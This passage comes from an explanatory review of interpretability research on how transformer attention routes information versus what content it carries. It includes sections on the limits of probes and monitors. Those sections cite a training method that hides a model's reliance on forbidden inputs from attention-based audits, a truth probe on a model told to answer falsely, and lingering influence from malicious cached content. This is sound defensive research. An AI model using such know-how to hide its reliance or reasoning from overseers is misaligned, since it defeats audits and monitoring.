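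Removing that bias by zeroing the start token's value raised the robot's successes from 107 to 140 out of 250, a gain of 13.2 percentage points. In a second run the gain was 6.0 points, which was only borderline significant, and halving the value gave a gain of 5.6 points. On five other tasks that reversed the original ones, such as closing the cabinet instead of opening it, zeroing raised successes from 99 to 118. The researchers have not found out why removing the bias helps.

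Masking the start token also passes its large share of attention to other tokens. It raised success by only 3.6 points, which could be chance. Zeroing improved success, whereas shrinking the first token's value in Llama 3.1 made predictions worse. The two experiments measured different things in different models, but in both, a small value on a heavily attended token affected the outcome.

### Changing how the robot's actions read one another

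On three of the tasks, the Duke researchers also edited routing among the action tokens in every layer, without changing the value vectors. The edits changed how each action token divided its attention among the 50 actions but kept the total the same.

| Routing among the actions | Successes out of 150 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58 | 38.7% |
| Equal attention to every action | 6 | 4.0% |
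| Shares shuffled by distance | 5 | 3.3% |
| Shares moved to other actions at random | 6 | 4.0% |
| One shared pattern based on distance | 64 | 42.7% |

With equal attention, the 50 planned actions became almost identical, and their spread fell to 2.4% of normal. For the last row, the researchers averaged how much attention an action gives to others at each distance before or after it in the plan. They did this separately for each head and used the average for every action and scene. They estimated the pattern on two tasks and applied it to the third. More surprisingly, the robot succeeded as often as before, although its routing among the actions no longer responded to what the camera saw.

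So the model needed a particular arrangement of attention by distance, but on these three tasks it did not need to adjust that arrangement to the content of each action. This was not true of the other two tasks, where applying the pattern from these three reduced successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21.

The success rates of 3% to 4% are lower than any overall rate after a value edit, but this does not show that routing matters more than content, because the routing edits changed what all 50 action tokens read, while the value edits changed only two tokens. These results come from one trained version of one model. The researchers found no extra attention at the ends in SmolVLA, a robot model that has no start token and lets each action read only earlier actions.

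### Two transplants with two predicted answers

A lower success rate shows that an edit did damage, but not what kind. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* by predicting a different answer for each transplant. In their small graph-following models, each transplant produced its predicted answer in about four cases out of five.

They repeated the experiment on Ouro-2.6B, a language model that runs its internal state through the same layers four times. Each prompt describes ten people who pass a letter around ("Alice passes the letter to Bob"), and the model has to say who holds it after eight passes. Suppose the letter in the donor prompt reaches Carol after seven passes, and Carol gives it to David. In the recipient prompt, Carol would give it to Emma, but the letter starts with someone else and ends up with Bob. If they copy the donor's attention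 pattern and it makes the model read the recipient prompt's sentence about Carol, the model should answer "Emma". If they copy the heads' output instead, it should answer "David".

Wu and colleagues made each transplant in 16 heads on 256 pairs of prompts. The column headings below use the names from this example.

| Copied from the donor | Emma (donor's place, recipient's text) | David (donor's answer) | Bob (recipient's answer) | Other |
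|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | 182 | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Head output | 7 | 240 | 5 | 4 |
| Values only | 24 | 0 | 221 | 11 |

The pattern transplant gave the predicted answer in 71.1% of cases and the output transplant in 93.8%. The pattern transplant never produced the donor's own answer, which is good evidence that it changed where the heads read without copying the donor's content.

Copying only the values usually left the answer unchanged, but this result doesn't show that values are unimportant. The two prompts in a pair share seven of their ten transfers, so the sentence the recipient was already reading usually had the same content in both.

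A second experiment gives stronger evidence about routing. Wu and colleagues trained a linear layer to adjust the state that enters Ouro's later passes, with the rest of the model frozen. The adjustment raised the number of correct answers on 256 eight-pass questions from 0 to 251. They then copied only the attention patterns of the 16 heads from an adjusted run into an unadjusted one, which gave 248 correct answers. Copying only the values gave none. In this case, changing where the heads read reproduced almost the whole effect of the adjustment.

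The same transplant was less effective in the graph models. Their accuracy at moving one step further rose from 39.2% to 99.7% with the adjustment, but only to 61.6% with the copied patterns alone. The rest of the effect must have depended on other parts of the state.

Wu and colleagues chose the heads using separate examples, and transplanting the patterns of 16 other heads in the same layers left 251 of the 256 answers unchanged. The graph experiment was less neutral in its selection of cases. It used three models picked because their intermediate outputs moved sometimes one step and sometimes two, and it scored transplants only where the model had read the graph correctly in both original runs.

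The tasks also suit the method unusually well because each answer sits in a short record, where the location and the name written there are easy to vary independently. In an ordinary document, changing what a passage says often changes which passages are relevant, and it would be harder to predict a separate answer for each transplant.

### Heads that read one word and write another

Wu and colleagues found their attention heads by testing transplants, which takes many runs. Another method takes less compute. It looks for *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from a long text, by checking whether the token a head attends to most is the one the model then writes. This works when the model copies a word, but it can miss heads that read one word and write another.

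*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is "Yuki" and two heads read from the words "Eiffel Tower". Head A gives those words 30% of its attention but writes nothing that favours "Yuki". Head B gives them only 8% but raises the score of "Yuki" by 1.3. This is possible because the vector at one word's position may also hold information about other words. A ranking by attention would place Head A above Head B.

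Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, measures what a head writes towards the correct answer. For a source with attention weight a and value v, the contribution is

contribution = a × u · (W_O v)

where W_O is the head's output matrix and u is the vector that the model uses to score the answer token. The method adds up the contributions from the passage that contains the answer, and subtracts the contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. A head that favours the answer equally from everywhere gets a score near zero.

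To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues replaced the queries of the top heads with average queries, so that these heads could no longer adjust where they read to suit the question. They therefore chose the heads by content but disabled them through routing. The test questions share few or no words with the passage that answers them. Qwen3-8B, a language model, normally scored 0.401 for overlap with the correct answers. Disabling the 50 heads that the new method ranked highest lowered the score to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads from the best earlier attention-based ranking lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads had little effect.

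Gema and colleagues tested whether removing any heads that push towards the answer would have this effect. They disabled heads that pushed towards it mainly from irrelevant parts of the text, and performance stayed near normal. Disabling the top heads left arithmetic and the recall of memorised facts largely intact, so these heads seem fairly specific to retrieval.

Another control weakens the case against attention weights. Gema and colleagues kept the comparison between the relevant passage and the rest of the text, but scored heads by attention alone. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowered performance to 0.148, about midway between the full method's 0.000 and the earlier ranking's 0.292. Across six models, disabling the heads chosen by the full method lowered performance more on three and about the same on two. On Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version lowered performance more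 when they disabled 20 or 50 heads. Part of the improvement over earlier rankings may therefore come from comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the text, though including what the heads write made the results more reliable.

The ranking did not transfer equally well to other tests. On a benchmark of questions that combine several facts, disabling the heads that the new method ranked highest cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. For three of the other models, though, disabling the top heads from an attention-based ranking reduced accuracy more. The new method also needs a known correct answer, so it is better suited to studying a model than to monitoring one when the correct answers are unknown.

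### What an attention weight establishes

Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how far a weight alone predicts what a source adds to the output. They define a source's contribution as a share of the output, which they split into three factors:

contribution share = attention weight × (length of the source's vector / length of the output) × alignment

The source's vector here is its value multiplied by the output matrix, and alignment is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. Alignment is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the three-source example, A, B and C have attention weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. Their contribution shares are 117%, −17% and 0%, because B's contribution opposes the output and C adds nothing.

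In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contribution over all tokens. With the first token excluded, the weights explained 45%, and weight multiplied by alignment explained 83%. These figures describe contributions to an attention layer's output, which may differ from effects on the final answer, as the robot's end tokens showed. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore also zeroed the values of the tokens that each measure ranked highest, excluding sinks. In all four language models they tested, zeroing the tokens with the largest contributions hurt predictions most, and zeroing those with the largest attention weights hurt them least.

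An overseer can still draw some conclusions from an attention weight. If the weight is exactly zero, the head took nothing directly from that source at that step. If it is above zero, the head read the source, but how much it took also depends on the value. A small weight therefore guarantees a small contribution only if the value is not unusually large. Attention weights also help cause a model's behaviour, since transplanting them changed answers in the predicted way. A monitor can use the weights without knowing what each source contributed, as long as they differ reliably between normal and bad cases.

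An auditor cannot tell from attention weights alone whether a forbidden source affected a decision. If a loan model gives a lot of attention to the applicant's postcode, the postcode may be acting as a sink, or its value may have no bearing on the decision. Low attention doesn't show that the postcode had no effect, because other tokens may already contain its information. Someone could also train the model in a way that hides its reliance on the postcode. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that reduces the attention on forbidden words while the model continues to rely on them.

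In either case, the auditor should rerun the decision, replacing the postcode's values with those from an application with a different postcode. If the decision changes, the model was using the postcode. If it doesn't, the auditor still has to change the postcode in the application itself, because the information may have reached the decision by another route.

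## Do a model's stored states hold answers, or directions to where answers are?

Information about an applicant's postcode can reach a loan decision through other tokens. Those tokens may store a *payload*, which is the wanted information itself (here, the postcode), or an *address*, which is information about where to read the postcode. Someone who searches a model's internal states for the postcode could find a payload but miss an address, even if the decision depends on that address.

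### How a model looks back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used these terms to explain how Llama-3-70B-Instruct follows short stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

By their account, the model gives each character, object and drink a label for its order of appearance, first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, further copies of those labels reach the last token of the prompt. Prakash and colleagues call the copy at the last token a *pointer* and the copy stored with the drink an address. An attention head matches the two as it would any query and key:

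score = (W_Q × pointer) · (W_K × address)

The copies don't have to be identical, as long as they give a high score when multiplied by the query and key matrices. This high score makes the head read from "coffee", and the OV circuit brings back the payload stored there.

The model does this twice in a row. The first lookback returns only the label "second drink". The model then uses that label as the pointer for the second, which returns "coffee". So the same stored information can be the payload of one step and the pointer for the next.

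Prakash and colleagues tested this account with a donor story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the state at the last token from the donor run into the original run, one layer at a time. If the copied state is a payload, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it is a pointer, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is correct in neither story.

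Copying the last token's state at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", while copying it after layer 56 made it answer "tea" in all 80 cases. So at layer 40, this state determines which drink the model will name, but copying it does not transfer the donor's drink.

In some stories, one character can see the other, and a transplant can then miss the information altogether. Copying the stored states for the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those for the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were copied, probably because the pointer and the address have to match and replacing only one breaks the link. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what this lookback retrieves, because their stories have only two characters. All the stories are short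 and follow fixed templates, so the layers and labels may differ in ordinary text.

### A frozen writer and a trained reader

These transplants show what the model uses, but a state may also hold things the model never uses. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) designed an experiment to separate what a state holds from what the model uses.

A prompt might set a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11 on separate lines, then give the operation a = b + 1 and ask for a. The answer is 19. The number 18 doesn't appear on the operation line, but the model has already read b = 18 when it gets there, so the keys and values it caches for that line could include the 18.

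To test this, Wu and Shomali split the model's work between a *writer* and a *reader*. The writer is the original, unchanged model, which processes the prompt and fills the KV cache. The reader is the same model at the question and answer positions, with a small set of extra trainable weights. Training changes how the reader uses the cache but not what the writer puts there, so anything the reader recovers must already be in the cache in some form.

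The reader gets three views of the same cache. In the open view, it can read every line. In the operation-only view, attention knockout hides every line except the operation. In the blocked view, attention knockout also hides the operation, so the reader's accuracy shows how often it would be right by guessing.

Wu and Shomali first tested this with boxes. The prompt says what each box holds and then gives an operation such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B", which names no item. In the operation-only view, where only the operation line's cache can be read, three untrained models named the right item in at most 6% of cases. Readers trained on that view did so in 75% to 100%. Other readers, trained on the same examples with nothing hidden, reached at most 25%. The readers evidently learned to use the operation line's cache only when they had nothing else to read, not from practice with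 the task alone.

### Changing which variable the model reads

The untrained Llama-3.1-8B does use the cached operation line, but mainly for routing. Wu and Shomali showed this by replacing the cache of the line a = b + 1 with the cache of a = c + 1 from another prompt. All four variables had the same values in both prompts. If the model reads c instead of b after the swap, it should answer 21 instead of 19.

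The model answered 21 on 64.2% of items, compared with 0.8% without a transplant. Because the transplanted cache might have contained the 20 or the 21, another test also hid the line c = 20, and the effect disappeared. The model was getting the number from the visible line, and the transplant had only changed which line it read.

They tested for a payload by hiding all four lines that set the variables. This time the donor prompt had the same operation, a = b + 1, but with b = 22. A reader that can get the stored value from the transplanted cache should answer 23. The untrained model did so on 11.7% of items, five percentage points more than without a transplant. The three trained readers did so on 46.7%, 50.0% and 50.8%.

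| Model | Reads the other variable: increase over no transplant | Gives the stored value with all variable lines hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.3 points | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained readers | 62.5 to 94.2 points | 46.7% to 50.8% |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 70.0 points | 19.2% |
| Mistral-7B, trained readers | 45.8 to 76.7 points | 30.0% to 32.5% |

In Llama, training added access to the payload without weakening the routing. Trained and untrained readers differ less in Mistral, partly because the untrained model already had some access to the payload.

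A further test shows that the untrained Llama relies little on the stored value. Its accuracy fell from 93.3% on ordinary prompts to zero when Wu and Shomali hid only the line that sets b, even though trained readers could often recover the value of b from the operation line.

### More than a variable's name

An obvious explanation for the routing result is that the transplant may have just copied the name c from the donor's line, and the model then looked up c as it would in any program. Wu and Shomali tested this in two ways, and the results differ between trained and untrained readers.

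For the untrained model, they wrote six-line programs and changed one attribute of the target variable at a time. The share of items on which the model followed the donor rose by 41 percentage points when only the name pointed to another variable, 32 when only the line's position did, and 13 when only the value did. A comment on the line had no effect. The name is the strongest part of the address, but the model also stores the position and, to a lesser extent, the value.

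The test of the trained readers used a prompt with b = 18 and c = 22, and a donor with b = 22. Both operation lines say a = b + 1, so if the stored state held only the name b, the readers would still find b = 18 and answer 19. Instead, the three readers gave the donor's answer, 23, on 46.7%, 30.0% and 50.8% of items. Hiding the line c = 22 reduced these figures by 22 to 38 percentage points. Apparently the readers used the stored 22 to search the visible text for a line with the same value. When no line contained 22, they gave the donor's answer on only 10% to 19% of items.

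Wu and Shomali conclude that the cache "addresses by value, not by name". This conclusion is too strong for the untrained model, which answered 23 on only 2.5% of items in this test and responded more to names and positions than to values in the other test. The effect was also weak in the trained Mistral readers.

In Llama, the address and the payload both depend mainly on the cached entry for the letter b in a = b + 1, at layers 12 to 15 of 32. Overwriting that entry in the untrained model cut its accuracy by 75 points. In about half of the cases, the model then added 1 to the old value of a, as if the line were a = a + 1. Transplanting the entry for b alone gave the trained readers about as much access to the stored value as transplanting the whole line.

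The entry holds 22, the value of b, not the final answer, 23. When Wu and Shomali asked for b instead of a, the trained readers answered 22 about as often as they had answered 23 for a. So the reader still has to add 1 when asked for a. A probe trained to find the final answer on the operation line could fail even though everything needed to compute it is there.

### How far the cache result goes

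Trained readers might compute something new from the cache instead of revealing a value already in usable form. Wu and Shomali did not compare readers of different capacities, so they can't rule this out. Some controls limit what the training could have supplied. Trained readers did worse than guessing on the swap task when the donor's values were all unrelated to the item. Accuracy was only 5.5% from a filler line after the operation, even though that line had access to more of the prompt. The information is therefore specific to the operation line, though extracting it may take a lot of work.

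The readers also failed on numbers outside their training range. Those trained on numbers from 10 to 25 scored between 3% and 17% on numbers from 30 to 45. They did badly when the answer was out of range, but well when only the other variables were. This suggests they learned to decode particular numbers rather than a general way of copying from the cache. Most of them also lost accuracy on ordinary prompts with every line visible.

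The main tests use very short synthetic programs with a single operation. Of five further model families, only Mistral-7B could perform the operation well enough to be included. Wu and Shomali ran both larger models with weights compressed to four bits and did not repeat the cache experiments at higher precision.

One of their own tests shows that models can sometimes use stored content directly without being trained to. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they hid the question after the model had read it and left only the answer choices visible. Accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 59.9%, compared with 34.6% for a model that had never seen the question. The model must have stored a lot about how the choices related to the question while reading them.

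The question comes at a different point in each task, which may explain this. In an exam prompt, it comes before the choices, so the model can evaluate each choice as it reads it. The program prompts don't specify which variable to report until the end, and a direction back to the text may be all the model needs.

### From request to fact

With the programs, all the information the model needs is in the prompt. When a model answers from facts it learned in training, there is no earlier line to point to. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked whether routing and content can still be distinguished in this case. They used questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and edited the model's internal state at the last token.

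They measured content by averaging the states for countries on each continent. The differences between these averages define a plane, and a state's position in the plane indicates which continent it most strongly represents. For routing, they took the difference between the states for two questions, such as one about Kenya and one about China, and removed both the part that lay in the plane and the part linked to choosing between two supplied records. The remaining direction distinguishes the two requests without using the measured continent content.

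In Qwen-2.5-3B, this direction showed which country the question was about from the first layer onwards. However, removing it harmed the answer more than random edits of the same size only in the last nine layers (28 to 36). At layer 32, removal made the model less sure but changed none of 96 answers. Reversing the direction changed 15 and moved the content at layer 36 towards the other country's continent. The request direction can therefore steer which fact the model retrieves, but reversing it left most answers unchanged.

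Wei and colleagues then used prompts that name two countries and ask about the first or the second. They fitted one request direction for all pairs and tested it on 48 new countries in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Removing this direction did less damage at later layers than at earlier ones, while removing the continent content still did damage at later layers. They call this a *routing-content handoff*. It resembles the result from the stories about drinks, where the last token held a pointer until about layer 52 and the drink itself after layer 56.

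Wei and colleagues checked whether a later layer had restored the request direction after a single removal, which would have hidden its importance. Removing the direction from Qwen at every layer from 32 to 36 lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by only another 0.21%, which supports the handoff.

Another check shows that the handoff depends on how they measured the request. When they built a separate direction for each pair of countries, removing it still did substantial damage in Qwen's last five layers. But these removals were also larger, with an average length of 80.5 compared with 16.4 for the shared direction. Nobody has tested the two directions with edits of equal size, so we don't know whether the choice of direction or the size of the edit explains the damage. In Llama, the earlier effect of the shared direction also depended on the countries used to fit it. The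 study shows that one measured part of the request loses influence, but other parts may keep their influence through the last layer.

The content they measured is also narrower than a general fact about Kenya. An edit fitted on answers such as "Africa" also moved answers towards another continent when the model had to reply with an adjective such as "African". But when the prompt assigned made-up codes to the continents, the edit worked for only one of the eleven codes that the models could use reliably. The edit evidently changes something the model uses for both nouns and adjectives but mostly doesn't use to produce a new code.

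### A message that changes the receiver's question

A state can also act as an address for another part of a system. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, studied this in a small language model they built around Global Workspace Theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to specialised processes that use it. Their experiment examines only what a receiving module does with a broadcast.

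One module in the model tracks who holds each object, and another tracks where each person is. They can communicate only through the workspace, so the model has to combine information from both to answer "Where is the football?" In one example, Jeff is holding the football in the room and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor example, Bill is holding it in the kitchen. In their experiment, He and Wu transplanted the first module's message from the donor example into the first example and compared the model's answer with three predictions.

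| What the second module does with the message | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

With the transplant, the models answered "hospital", or its equivalent in other examples, in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The donor example never placed Bill in the hospital, so the message must have acted as an address.

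He and Wu then looked for the step at which the message has its effect. They left the transplanted message in place but restored the second module's original queries, and the original answer returned in 2,047 of the 2,048 cases. They then left the original message in place and installed only the queries the transplant had produced, which reproduced the transplant's answer, again in 2,047 cases. The message affected the answer almost entirely by changing what the second module looked up.

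This result is unusually clean because the model has only 6.9 million parameters and a single channel between modules. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, He and Wu transplanted a name that the model later had to find in a table of codes. The model gave the predicted answer in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. When the answer changed, the change almost always depended on the attention weights, as before.

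A broadcast doesn't always carry an address, either. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. After the transplant, one gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases and the other gave the combined answer in all 512. Both failed when the workspace was switched off, and a standard transplant with only two possible outcomes couldn't distinguish them. In another design, where one module could read all the records, the model hardly used the broadcast. It still got 2,017 of 2,048 answers right when everything the modules received from the workspace was erased.

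### One router for paintings, beliefs and memories

A text may say that a cup is blue in reality, green in a painting and red in Alice's beliefs. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) make the broader proposal that language models keep these colours in a common kind of value slot and use one shared router to select which colour to read.

The main evidence comes from learned subspaces, which are small sets of directions in the internal state that an optimiser finds by trial. Copying a donor's state along these directions switched the model's answer from one colour to the other. A subspace trained on one context, such as hypotheticals, also switched the answer in others, such as beliefs and memories. This worked in 79% to 92% of cases across three small models, compared with 28% to 38% for random subspaces.

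This is reasonable evidence that the contexts share some machinery, but weaker evidence for a router that the model itself uses. Directions that Steele and colleagues built by hand worked no better than random ones, so the result depends on the optimiser. One of the three models barely passed the transfer threshold they had set in advance. The evidence that the router is separate from the value slot also comes partly from a companion paper.

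In another of their experiments, the prompt gave a rule for sending objects to Anna or Ben by colour. In Qwen2.5-3B, one edit changed the colour the model reported in every case but never changed the person it chose. A different edit changed the person in every case and the reported colour in 32%. If this holds up, a monitor that correctly reads the colour a model would report could still be wrong about the colour the model reasons with. However, the Qwen result comes from a single training run, and the separation was much less complete in Falcon3, where the edit for the reported colour also changed the person in 49% of cases.

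### What probes find and what they miss

A probe, like Wu and Shomali's trained reader, can recover information that the model itself doesn't use. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such information may be left over from earlier processing.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, with a long stretch of filler after each assignment, and then asked for the first key's word. The model often gave the wrong word. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

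They describe the gap as a ratio between used and available information:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the correct word, Y is the model's answer and H is its internal state. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Choosing among 50 equally likely words takes about 5.6 bits. The bound that Karim and colleagues use implies that a probe with 74% accuracy recovered at least 3.4 of those bits. The model answered incorrectly on all of these trials, so most of that information never affected its answers.

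"Routing" in their formula means the link from the internal state to the answer, not the choice of which token to read. The correct word had already reached the position from which the model answers, so attention must have delivered it. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, repeating the assignment near the question raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. This remedy is useful, but it gives the model a fresh copy to read, so it doesn't show that the old copy became usable.

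A probe can also predict a behaviour well while missing most of the features that affect it most strongly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They split the model's state into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state with only a few active features. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how strongly each affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

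Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only in the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On held-out statements, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The features that ranked highly only in the probe therefore have some effect on the model's answers, but they are a poor guide to what drives them.

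Addresses cause the opposite problem, because a state can determine the answer without containing it. Suppose an agent is paying an invoice, and a fraudster has added a second account number at the bottom. The state that determines which number the agent copies may hold only the equivalent of "the last account on the page". A probe trained to detect the fraudster's number would find nothing there. A monitor would have to look at what the agent reads next, or use a probe trained on the address.

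Developers can check in advance what a probe is detecting by using transplants like He and Wu's, where the expected output differs depending on whether the model ignores a state, repeats its answer or uses it as an address. They would need to repeat the check after any further training, since Wu and Shomali's readers needed only a small set of extra weights to let the model report a stored value it had hardly used before.

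This distinction also matters when an operator removes a document from an agent's cache after the agent has read it. If later tokens stored only an address, the agent can no longer use the document, as when Llama's accuracy fell from 93.3% to zero without the line for b. If they stored content, much of the document's influence remains, as it did on the exam questions. Deleting a malicious web page from the cache may therefore not be enough, and the operator would also have to remove everything the agent processed after reading it.

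## Why does a model read where it reads, and is that separable from content?

A model stores an address as content, but the address becomes routing when a later head uses it to select where to read. Ordinary attention weights also depend on content, because their queries and keys are computed from what earlier layers have written. A critic can therefore argue that routing is only content seen one layer later, and that nobody can interpret attention weights without first interpreting the content that produced them.

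The premise is true of every standard transformer. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the model computes routing from content, which researchers can now trace in some detail.

### How one head changes what another reads

An earlier head can affect the queries, keys or values of a later one. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Suppose an earlier head copies the information "the previous word was Aunt" to the position of "Sally". This is *key composition*, because it changes the key at "Sally" so that a later head at the second "Aunt" can find that position. In *query composition*, the earlier head writes to the second "Aunt" and changes the query that the later head matches against keys. In *value composition*, the earlier head writes information at "Sally" that the later head then copies.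 Key and query composition change routing, while value composition changes content.

One head can act on both sides of a score at once, because it writes at every position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) splits the score into four terms to show this. Suppose the vectors were single numbers. The stream holds 3 at the reading position, of which the earlier head wrote 1, and 5 at the source, of which it wrote 2. The score is then

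3 × 5 = (2 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 2) = 6 + 4 + 3 + 2

Without the earlier head, the score would be 6. The head adds 4 through the key, 3 through the query, and 2 through both together.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) measures the effects of keys and queries on attention separately. Its experiments inject a concept into a model's internal state and track how the attention scores of certain heads change. In every model, removing the part of the change that came through the keys altered the attention weights more than removing the part that came through the queries. Over the whole prompt, the effect was three to seven times as large.

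Key composition can make an attention pattern look senseless. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to countries that don't fit the surrounding text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head at the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related information at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Other African countries gave a median of 0.27, above Zambia's weight but far below Ivory Coast's, so the pattern is real but inconsistent. The attention map accurately shows that the head read from the position of "a", but the word there doesn't explain why.

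### What attribution graphs left out

Anthropic's researchers had earlier developed *attribution graphs*, which trace how features, like those a sparse autoencoder finds, influence one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. They froze the attention weights at their values on that prompt so that the influences could be added up. Each head then takes a fixed weighted sum, so one feature's influence on another through that head is a single number.

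Freezing the routing made it possible to follow the content, but the resulting graphs no longer showed why the model read where it did. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph had a strong link from the word "Sally" to the answer "Sally". This link shows that the model gave that answer because it had read the word, but not why it read that word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. In a multiple-choice question, for example, answering is mostly a matter of choosing which option to read.

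### Breaking a score into pairs of features

Their remedy, *QK attribution*, starts from the score before the softmax. They first train sparse autoencoders on every layer, so that they can write the state at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error term for whatever the features miss. They then put both sums into the formula for the score:

score = (f₁ + f₂ + … + bias + error)ᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) (g₁ + g₂ + … + bias + error)

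The f's are the features at the reading position and the g's are those at the source. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of f and g, and the terms add up exactly to the score. Sorting them by size shows which pairs raised the head's score for that source and which lowered it.

A model has many heads, so the method also has to find the ones that matter for each link in the graph. Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's contribution to a link, called the *head loading*, as the product of the head's attention weight and how strongly its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. They apply QK attribution to the heads with high loadings.

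In one prompt, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no: "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answered "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it answered "No". They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Information travelled from "banana" to the colour word in both versions, but the versions differed in which attention heads carried it. Much of it was generic information about nouns that did not explain the different answers.

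One group of heads, called concordance heads, carried information from "banana" to "yellow", and another group, called discordance heads, carried it to "red". QK attribution shows that this happened because pairing "yellow" at the reading position with "banana" at the source raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. The concordance heads then write something like "plausible property", and the discordance heads write something like "discordant statement".

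Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads read less from "banana", the discordance heads read more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", although the prompt still contained "yellow". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The banana prompt supports the critic's premise, since which heads read depends on the content at two positions. But it also shows why routing is worth studying separately, because someone who decoded only what the heads collected from "banana" would miss the comparison that determines the answer.

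### Where the explanations run out

A QK attribution explains one source's score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of every other source. A head may read from a paragraph mainly because nothing else scored well. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the competing scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, directly account for the competition between sources for a head's attention. They split the state at each position by which earlier component wrote it, then split each piece again along the directions the head's QK circuit responds to. They remove the most important pieces one by one, recalculating the softmax over all sources each time, until the weight on the chosen source falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are their explanation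 for the read. On most tasks, this gave circuits two to ten times smaller than those from an earlier version of the method that ignored the softmax.

Many of these pieces still have no clear meaning. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each one and tested whether the description picked out the right examples better than chance. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of the pieces in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The same component can also respond to different information in different settings. When they gave the models one task in several languages, the circuits reused components across languages, but the information passed between those components was often specific to one language.

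An explanation that fits each example can also miss the general rule. Luger and colleagues studied an attention head that links the two tokens of a year, so that "776" reads from "1" in "1776". The attributions suggested it would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Two reasons for reading the same box

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a suspected reason why an attention head reads where it does, then test for it. Their prompts list nine objects in nine boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A head might find the right box by looking for the word "jam" or, if it has stored that the jam came second, by looking for the second box.

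To isolate one of these reasons, they compare keys that match the query in that respect with keys that don't, and try to keep everything else the same. With q for the query and k for the key, they calculate

ΔC = average of qkᵀ over matching pairs − average of qkᵀ over mismatched pairs

Whatever the two groups share cancels out, and the remaining matrix describes how queries and keys interact through the chosen feature. A standard decomposition of that matrix gives the directions that carry the feature in the queries and in the keys. In Llama 3.1-8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions, and object identity nine or ten.

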